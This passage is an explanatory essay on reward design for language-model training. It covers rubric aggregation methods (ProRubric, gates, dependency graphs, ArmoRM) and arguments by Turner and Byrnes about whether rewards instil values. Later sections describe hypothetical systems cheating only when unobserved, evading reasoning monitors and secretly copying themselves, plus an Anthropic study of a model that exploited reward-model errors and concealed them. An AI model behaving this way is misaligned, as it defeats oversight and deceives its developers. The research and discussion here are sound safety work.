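A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised each reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, while adding a medical term raised it by 7.3. Grouping without rewriting removed the increase from adding the term, but deleting the advice still did not lower the reward any further than before.

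### What the trained policies did

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with different rewards and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each case, the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that practising doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training never used these criteria.

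| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

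With the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. Training made the model's answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Two AI judges that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of the pairs it decided and the other in 94%.

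Length alone doesn't explain the fall, since much shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. A version that tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the credit for formatting and duplicates didn't help either.

Grouping changes what each criterion earns. ProRubric divides a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out dangers and deciding where the patient should go. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of group $k$. The reward is

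$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Suppose a policy recommends urgent care 10% of the time and, independently, explains how to take a temperature 50% of the time. Under the sum with five equal weights, raising the temperature explanation to 90% adds 0.08 to the expected reward. If the two criteria form a group, it adds only 0.016, because the group still fails whenever the policy doesn't recommend urgent care. Raising urgent care from 10% to 50% adds 0.08 under either rule. Grouping therefore rewards improvement on the easy item less while the policy rarely gets the hard one right.

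The grouped version with the original wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the sum caused some of the loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still lets one group compensate for another. That can't be the whole explanation, since the single-group version has no other groups to add and reached only 36.9. Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier seen a similar reversal and blamed rubrics that leave out important failures. Such omissions would hurt every version in the table, so they may account for much of the rest.

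An AI judge, not doctors, scored both measures. On a separate test, its agreement with doctors' judgements was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average doctor.

The result also depends on the subject. In a comparison across four fields, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria can often be met just by mentioning something. Scientific criteria may require a derivation, and 195 of 300 attempts to earn credit by naming an item left the reward unchanged. A weighted sum may suit some tasks, since it did slightly better than ProRubric on a test of research questions, where the goal is to cover many points.

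Strict grouping has two drawbacks. A reply that gets the emergency right but misses a trivial item in the same group earns nothing for that group. And with a single group, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets sampled in training, so those sets gave GRPO no training signal.

### Gates and vetoes

A more selective repair lets only the essential criteria block the score. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, multiply the weighted sum by a gate:

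$$\tilde r=m\sum_k w_k s_k.$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for criterion $k$. The gate $m$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. A similar gate handles formatting faults, such as endless repetition. If urgent care is an essential criterion, the dangerous reply's score falls from 0.8 to 0, while the safe reply's score stays at 0.6.

A gate can therefore express that nothing else counts unless the essential criteria hold. But it gives all failing responses the same score, so a helpful reply that omits the hospital and a page of nonsense both get 0. If every sampled reply omits the hospital, training gets no signal about what to improve.

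Yu and colleagues trained a model on questions about images and tested it on 15 benchmarks. With three sets of training data, their method raised the average score by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking only the final answer. The method also includes separate checks of intermediate steps, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the gate alone.

Other designs differ in how much of the score one failure affects. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and all positive criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, an agent that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score only on the dimension that contains the rule. The final reward is a weighted average over dimensions, so high scores on other dimensions can still make up for the violation.

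### Dependencies between criteria

Some criteria matter only in combination with a particular other one. Citing evidence deserves little credit if the claims are false, and omitting a caveat about medical uncertainty is a fault only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph, with an arrow from each condition to the criterion that depends on it. Let $p_i$ be the judge's estimate of the probability that criterion $i$ holds. The method replaces it with

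$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr),$$

where the product runs over the conditions $j$ for criterion $i$. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if the condition fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without it. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities. Criteria with negative weights work in the same way, so a penalty shrinks when its condition is absent.

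If urgent care is a strong prerequisite for the other four items in the doctor's rubric, the dangerous reply scores $4\times0.2/5=0.16$ and the safe one still scores 0.6. If it is a weak prerequisite, the dangerous reply scores 0.48. Unlike a gate, the graph still gives a failing reply some credit for the other items it meets, so two failing replies can get different scores in training.

The graph is also less sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If the judge is only 70% sure that a reply recommends urgent care, and that item is a strong prerequisite, the other items keep 76% of their credit. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lv and colleagues report an average score across three benchmarks of 72.6 for the graph, 66.4 for the plain sum and 64.0 for strict gating. Strict gating also scored lowest with a second model. Yu and colleagues check many of their criteria with code instead of a judge,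 which may make their gate less brittle.

The graph can shrink a criterion's effect but can't reverse it. In the engineer's machine from the earlier examples, switching from inch nuts to metric nuts lowers the value by 3 if the bolts are inch and raises it by 8 if they are metric. With one criterion for metric bolts and one for metric nuts, no permitted value of $\lambda$ reproduces this. Adding criteria for inch bolts and inch nuts solves the problem. Metric bolts then get 2 points and inch bolts 3, while metric nuts get 8 points only if the bolts are metric and inch nuts get 3 only if the bolts are inch. The totals are 10 and 6 for the matched machines and 2 and 3 for the mismatched ones, as the engineer wants. The method therefore depends on a list that includes the right criteria and on a correct graph for every rubric.

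### When a judge scores some criteria more strongly

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Many judges produce a continuous score, such as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", and they are more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *gain* $\Delta_k$ as its average score when a response truly meets it, minus its average score when a response doesn't. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the difference in reward between responses $i$ and $j$ splits exactly into three terms:

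$$R_i-R_j=\frac{\bar\Delta(S_i-S_j)}{K}+\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})+\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk}).$$

Here $S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ meets, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if response $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the remaining error in the judge's score.

For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 10, 4 and 4, and an unmet criterion scores 0. One response meets the last two and averages 8/3. Another meets only the first and averages 10/3, so it ranks higher despite meeting fewer criteria. In the formula, the first term puts the response that meets two criteria ahead by 2, but the unequal gains subtract 8/3.

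Rescaling every criterion so that the gains are equal can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's errors, so rescaling removes the second term but enlarges the third.

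The proposed alternative limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, it splits all the scores into a low and a high cluster, and clips every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. In the example, the range is 0 to 4, so the first response keeps its average of 8/3 and the second falls to 4/3. Clipping raised the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2%. Training a model with the clipped scores as the reward raised its score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when the scores were unclipped.

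Fan and colleagues define the better response as the one that meets more criteria. If the criterion with a gain of 10 were urgent care, the original ranking would have been right and clipping would have made it wrong. The method makes the sum a more accurate count of the criteria met, so it can't represent any interaction between criteria that the count leaves out.

### Scoring the checklist as a whole

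A judge can also read the entire rubric and give the response a single mark. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and found that it worked best overall. In one of their medical experiments, a model trained on marks from a judge without a rubric scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it had a rubric written from the reference answer.

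In principle, a single mark can reflect any interaction between criteria that the judge detects. The judge can fail a reply for omitting urgent care, accept either of two good explanations, or lower the score if the two contradict each other. But the developer can no longer see which criterion changed the score or adjust its weight directly, and the judge has to apply the whole list at once. In the clinical experiments, one mark for the checklist did about as well as ProRubric, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

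Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine both approaches because criteria scored independently may miss interactions within a response. They add a separate overall mark $s_g$ to the rubric score $s_r$. For prompts with no requirements that code can check, the reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+\alpha s_g}{1+\alpha}.$$

If the overall mark is 0.2 for the dangerous reply and 0.7 for the safe one, then with $\alpha=1$ they score 0.50 and 0.65. The overall mark accounts for the interaction that the separate criteria miss, but many easy criteria can still outweigh it. In this example, the dangerous reply scores higher again if $\alpha$ is below 0.4. Weng and colleagues gradually lower $\alpha$ during training, which weakens the protection.

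On a benchmark for judging responses, the combined reward, including code checks where possible, raised one model's accuracy from 66.3% to 78.1%.

### Reward models with several learned dimensions

A reward model can learn separate scores for different qualities instead of checking written criteria. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Most of these ratings rise with length, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score to remove the correlation. A small network then reads the prompt and chooses the weights:

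$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,r'_i(x,y),$$

where $r'_i$ is the adjusted rating and the weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1. A prompt that invites a dangerous answer can give more weight to safety, and a maths problem can give more to correctness. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Since ArmoRM adds the separate ratings, the length correction and the variable weights all at once, this comparison doesn't show how much the variable weights contribute.

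With fixed weights, the effect of one dimension can't depend on another. Suppose someone asks for the dose of a medicine. Detailed instructions make a correct answer more useful but a wrong answer more convincing, and so more dangerous. The four kinds of answer might have the following values.

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 6 | 10 |
| **Wrong** | 3 | 0 |

Detail raises the score of a correct answer by 4 and lowers the score of a wrong one by 3, so no fixed weight on detail fits both, just as no single score fitted the engineer's metric bolts.

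ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, so the prompt can interact with a quality of the response. For example, detail can count for more in a request for instructions than in a yes-or-no question. But every answer to the dosage question gets the same weights, so detail can't raise the score of correct answers and lower the score of wrong ones. Judges compare responses to the same prompt, and GRPO ranks them. Among those responses, ArmoRM's score is an ordinary weighted sum of its dimensions.

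The variable weights also make ArmoRM harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, treats an average over ArmoRM's dimensions as only an approximation, because the direction the model rewards changes with the prompt.

A single dimension could instead capture the interaction between detail and correctness. Each rating comes from a neural network that takes the full prompt and response as input, so the network could learn a score for "detail that is correct". Alternatively, the network that sets the weights could also take the response as input, and lower the weight on detail when the answer is wrong, or make it negative if negative weights were allowed.

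*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds dimensions without collecting separate ratings. A language model turns both responses in each of 550,000 comparisons into vectors, and the researchers subtract the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which these differences vary most. Each direction $w_i$ gives a response the score $w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the response's vector.

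Some directions correspond to recognisable qualities. With a small model, one direction chose the preferred response in 96% of comparisons about humour, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model with one trained score. On a general benchmark, the best direction scored 73.5%, hardly above the ordinary model's 73.3%. The figures for the directions are somewhat inflated, because Luo and colleagues report the best of 100 directions on each test.

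To adapt to a new user, they give each direction a weight $k_i$ according to how well it predicts a few of that user's choices. The combined score is

$$\sum_i k_i\bigl(w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)\bigr)=\Bigl(\sum_i k_iw_i\Bigr)\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

The right-hand side contains a single direction, so each user gets an ordinary linear score. The method makes it easy to find a suitable direction for each user, but any interaction must already be present in $\phi(x,y)$.

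Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions that are uncorrelated in the data, but this doesn't make values separable, because the value of one quality can still depend on another. If machines are assembled at random, the type of bolt may be uncorrelated with the type of nut, but each machine still works only if the two match.

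## Whether the reward has to state the values at all

The methods so far try to make a score match what the designer wants, but a reward can work as training even if it describes the designer's wishes poorly. For example, a trainer who wants her dog to stand on its hind legs on command may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. She doesn't value lifted paws in themselves, but the treat makes the dog more likely to stand on its next attempt.

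Alex Turner, who answered davidad as TurnTrout in the exchange about motives, uses this example in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, where he criticises a common two-step plan. The first step, outer alignment, is to write an objective that captures what people want. The second, inner alignment, is to train a system that pursues exactly that objective. Turner thinks both steps are extremely hard and neither is necessary.

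### Reward as reinforcement

In a policy-gradient algorithm, taking action $a$ in situation $s$ changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is how much better the action turned out than expected. The last factor is the direction of parameter change that would make the action more likely. The reward affects only $A$, which sets the size and sign of the change. The reward therefore strengthens whatever computations produced the action, and nothing in the formula requires the system to adopt the reward as its goal. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it.

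Suppose a robot shopkeeper gives correct change with probability $1/(1+e^{-(h+f)})$, where $h$ is the strength of an honest habit and $f$ is the strength of a habit of pleasing inspectors, which counts only when an inspector is present. The reward is 1 for correct change and 0 for wrong change, which is exactly what the owner wants. But an inspector attends every training session, so each success strengthens both habits equally. If both grow from 0 to 2, the robot gives correct change 98% of the time with an inspector and 88% without. A second robot starts with $h=0$ and $f=4$. It already gives correct change 98% of the time in training, so further training changes it little, and without an inspector it gives correct change only 50% of the time.

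So a sound reward can produce bad values, and the dog's treats show that good behaviour doesn't require a sound reward. Turner also gives a reason not to want a system that pursues its score. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and builds a system that cares only about how many diamonds an expert thinks a plan will produce. The system will prefer a plan that fools the expert into a high estimate over an honest plan with a lower one. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective has inputs that exploit it. A designer who succeeded in making the system pursue its score would therefore have a system that searches for mistakes in how the score was defined. He points out that nobody knows how to write an objective that would withstand this search, even for the task of copying one strawberry and then doing nothing.

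Turner's main evidence comes from people, whose values grew out of rewards that would be disastrous as a description of a good life. The brain has reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising its output. Turner also cites a 1986 case of a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode and did so for whole days, neglecting her family and her health.

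If Turner is right, designers should worry less about how a reward function would score a very capable system's plans and more about what the function reinforces early in training. He also thinks a system could have some bad values and still act well, as long as it cares enough about people. But nobody can yet reliably predict which values a given series of rewards will produce, which he acknowledges is the central unsolved problem, so his argument removes one test of a good reward function without replacing it.

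Turner reports that the researcher Rohin Shah compares the claim that "training produces a system that gets high reward" to Newtonian mechanics, and the account of single updates to quantum mechanics. The claim about high reward is less accurate but easier to reason with. It should work best when training is long and covers situations like those the system will later meet, and worst in the case of the shopkeeper left alone.

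### Byrnes's argument against behaviourist rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that a system's desires can differ from its reward function, but he expects the usual kind of reward function to produce bad desires. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. A reward model that scores a chatbot's reply is behaviourist.

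He begins by noting that such a reward can punish only the misconduct it detects. A penalty for lying is therefore also a penalty for getting caught lying, and a system can't learn from the reward function which one the designer meant. Suppose an accounting assistant has 100 chances to fake a missing receipt. A reviewer would catch 95 of the fakes, each for a penalty of 10, and the other five would earn 1 each.

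| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never fake a receipt | 0 |
| Always fake a receipt | −945 |
| Fake only when the reviewer won't notice | 5 |

Honesty sometimes lowers the assistant's reward, while "be honest unless you can get away with it" never does. Catching 99 fakes instead of 95 lowers the third policy's total to 1, which is still the highest. If the assistant can't tell the two kinds of fake apart, never faking earns the most reward.

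Developers could plant fake opportunities to cheat and punish the assistant for taking them. Byrnes thinks this would mostly teach it which opportunities are traps. A prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times still wants to escape, and he will leave if a riot empties the prison. Honesty is the simpler rule, but Byrnes doesn't expect training to favour it for that reason. Systems that play Pac-Man already learn to avoid the ghosts except when the ghosts turn blue, and an exception for undetected cheating is no harder to learn if it earns reward.

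The last step in Byrnes's argument goes from small tricks to large ones. Byrnes expects a capable system that has learned to like undetected rule-breaking to also like the idea of secretly copying itself onto the internet. The copy could gather money and computing power, which would help with almost any goal.

This step depends most on the kind of system Byrnes has in mind. He is writing mainly about "brain-like" AI, a future form of model-based reinforcement learning in which the system imagines plans and judges them with a learned value function. Such a system could reject or adopt a plan it has never tried, before any reward arrives. People do this when they refuse an addictive drug that would activate their reward circuitry. He extends the argument to language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning rather than imitating text. In 2025 he thought training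 on human ratings was too weak a source of new abilities to produce such schemes, but he was more worried about heavier training on automatically checked tasks.

### Rewarding thoughts

If Byrnes is right about why people turn out well, they are weaker evidence for Turner. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you let it destroy a planet of happy aliens, and nobody would ever find out. Most people would refuse, and Byrnes thinks this is partly because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. Human social drives respond to thoughts as well as to events, so they aren't behaviourist. People would then show that a reward can instil values without stating them, but not that rewarding outward conduct is enough to do so.

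Byrnes suggests how this might work in the brain. An inborn mechanism recognises faces and voices, and a second detector learns to respond to other signs that a person is present. This detector also responds when someone only thinks about another person, but it learns only when somebody is there. If it also learned from thoughts of absent people, which never come with a face or a voice, it would stop responding to those thoughts, and compassion for absent people would fade.

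Byrnes wants designers to look for artificial rewards with similar effects, but he has no finished design, and his account of the brain is a hypothesis. Rewarding internal states isn't automatically safer. Curiosity is such a reward, and he thinks it makes alignment harder.

One reader objected to Byrnes's argument that an imperfect internal signal fails like an imperfect external one, because a system could learn to produce the inner signs of sincerity while planning to cheat. Byrnes partly agreed. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of fake receipts, and a monitor of the assistant's reasoning independently misses 10%. Together they miss only 0.5% at first, but training rewards the fakes that get past both, so that share can grow. People similarly evade their own compassion when they avoid learning how a factory treats its workers. An internal reward can make dishonesty harder to learn, but it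 removes the incentive only if the system can't find thoughts that the monitor misses.

Another critic pointed out that training rewards actions over a limited period, so it shouldn't reinforce schemes whose benefits come much later. Byrnes answered that planning can extend beyond the experience that shaped it, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son's thirty-year career plan. That answer is strong for brain-like planners but weaker for systems that mostly repeat strategies rewarded in training.

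The same critic argued that overseers needn't be perfect, only good enough that the system can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes replied that he was asking what the system would want to do if it were sure no one would notice, not whether it would get that chance. This makes his claim easier to defend but less alarming, because a developer with good monitoring might still get honest work from the accounting assistant.

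### A model that learned to please its scorer

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this dispute in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and memos that presented these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning. The five they held back included a liking for colour words in Spanish replies.

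When the original model had the opportunity to exploit one of the five held-back errors, it did so 17% of the time. After all the training, this rate rose to 45%, compared with only 20% for a model that had the same later training but never read the documents. What the model had read about reward models explains the increase. The content of the reward function alone doesn't explain it, because the function gave no points for a colour word in Spanish.

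In another test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered quirk, such as a preference for blocks of code. It then answered a question about a different article. The trained model was more likely to adopt the quirk if the article attributed it to reward models rather than to a group such as mathematicians. The original model showed almost no such difference. However, Marks and colleagues could not explain why a smaller difference also appeared in models that hadn't read the documents.

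A few of the example responses had accidentally exploited held-back errors. But when the researchers skipped training on the examples and used only reinforcement learning, the rate of exploiting held-back errors still rose, so those examples can't be the whole explanation.

The results support Turner's claim that reward strengthens something more general than the behaviour it scores. They also show that reward can strengthen the disposition Byrnes fears, since the documents made clear that users disliked many of the rewarded quirks. The reward function also heavily penalised any mention of reward-model errors, which led the model to conceal them. Under hostile questioning, the share of responses that discussed the errors fell from 39% to 3%, while the model exploited them more often.

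But the researchers set out to create this disposition. They explicitly described the scorer's errors and rewarded 47 quirks that had little in common except being on the list, so "do what reward models like" was an unusually good explanation. The experiment shows that training can produce such a model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does.

"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" gives modest support to looking beyond behaviour. Four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The team that could only converse with the model failed after more than 70 hours. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's internals all succeeded. One researcher needed only 90 minutes with a tool that splits a network's activity into interpretable features. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data by meaning could turn up the same documents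 as the tool, so it isn't clear how much the internal evidence added.

### Predicting preferences from training history

If a reward doesn't determine what a system will value, designers need another way to predict it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 small agents to find objects in mazes. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others had a second goal in a later stage. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals, with 100 mazes for each pair.

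Training did not directly constrain most of these choices, but they were far from random. For the 108 agents trained without decoy objects, Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict choices from the scores. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

The agents' preferences also reflected their whole training history. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage. Brown and Young predict this by assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and that training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level.

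In a simplified version, suppose all features are learned equally fast and that level is 4. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red diamond then starts with a value of 2 because it is red, and training on it raises "red" to 3 and "diamond" to 1. The red diamond is now worth 4 but the red cross is worth 5, though the second stage never rewarded crosses. With the stages reversed, the diamond would be worth 5 and the cross 4, so the last reward function alone isn't enough to predict the result in either case.

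The full model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. It did better than a version that used only the last stage, but only slightly better than one that left out the order of the stages, so order explains little of the variation. A version in which features could interact did worse, but it also lacked some of the main model's other links between features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions.

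This is the kind of prediction that Turner's approach needs, on a very small scale. The study used one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Adding up the effects of colour and shape works for these objects, but a similar sum seems much less likely to predict how a chatbot will weigh honesty against kindness.

### Norms fitted to a role

A designer who could choose a system's values would still have to decide what they should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that a single score can guide a system on a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort. For a general assistant, it proposes using the norms of the assistant's role instead, which are standards that the people affected could agree on. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what a user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user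 and refuse to harm others. On this view, a rater who marks a reply as helpful is judging whether it is a good reply of its kind, not reporting a preference about the world.

Giving an assistant a specific role makes it easier to judge its behaviours one at a time, because raters have to imagine less of the context. Someone rating replies from a hospital pharmacy's assistant, for example, knows roughly who is asking and what other staff will check.

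But norms interact too. A counsellor should keep a client's secrets and should also protect people from serious harm, so whether keeping a secret is right depends on what the secret is. The norms of one role also depend on the norms of other roles. A defence lawyer may properly present only one side of a case because a prosecutor presents the other and a judge hears both. The same conduct would be a serious fault in a client's only adviser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes many AI systems with different norms, so a designer who writes the norms for one would have to know something about the others.

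The paper points to formal logics of duty and argument that can represent such relations. For instance, in an argumentation framework, one argument can defeat another, and a conflict may leave more than one defensible set of conclusions. As with a CP-net, someone still has to supply the relations between the norms. Little work has been done to combine these logics with machine learning.

The paper's more immediate proposal is to train assistants on human judgements of good assistance. Norms are a better description of what to aim for, but a judge still has to consider them together. If the judge marks each norm separately and a developer adds up the marks, the reply that doesn't say to take a feverish baby to hospital can again get the highest total.

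### Which limits on expressibility remain

If Turner is right, the theorems about what rewards can express still hold, because they concern which rankings of policies a reward can match. But failing to match the intended ranking matters less. No reward on single steps can make both of the caretaker's acceptable policies better than the others. Yet an owner who rewards him for locking the north gate and leaving the south gate open will get exactly one locked gate every evening, which is all the owner wanted. He can't learn from this reward that locking only the south gate would do as well, so he may not know what to do if the north lock breaks, depending on what else he has learned.

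A reward's blind spots remain. Equal scores for stories with male and female surgeons still give training no reason to balance the two.

A slightly higher score for "heads" also still pushes a model steadily towards always answering heads, whatever its motives. The dog trainer avoids this problem by changing what she rewards. Once the dog lifts its paws reliably, she gives treats only for standing up. Her rewards depend on the dog's current behaviour, like the recomputed scores used to train a language model to flip a fair coin.

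Turner's argument also applies only to scores used for training. If a developer compares two finished models by their average scores and releases the winner, those scores have to rank the two models correctly.
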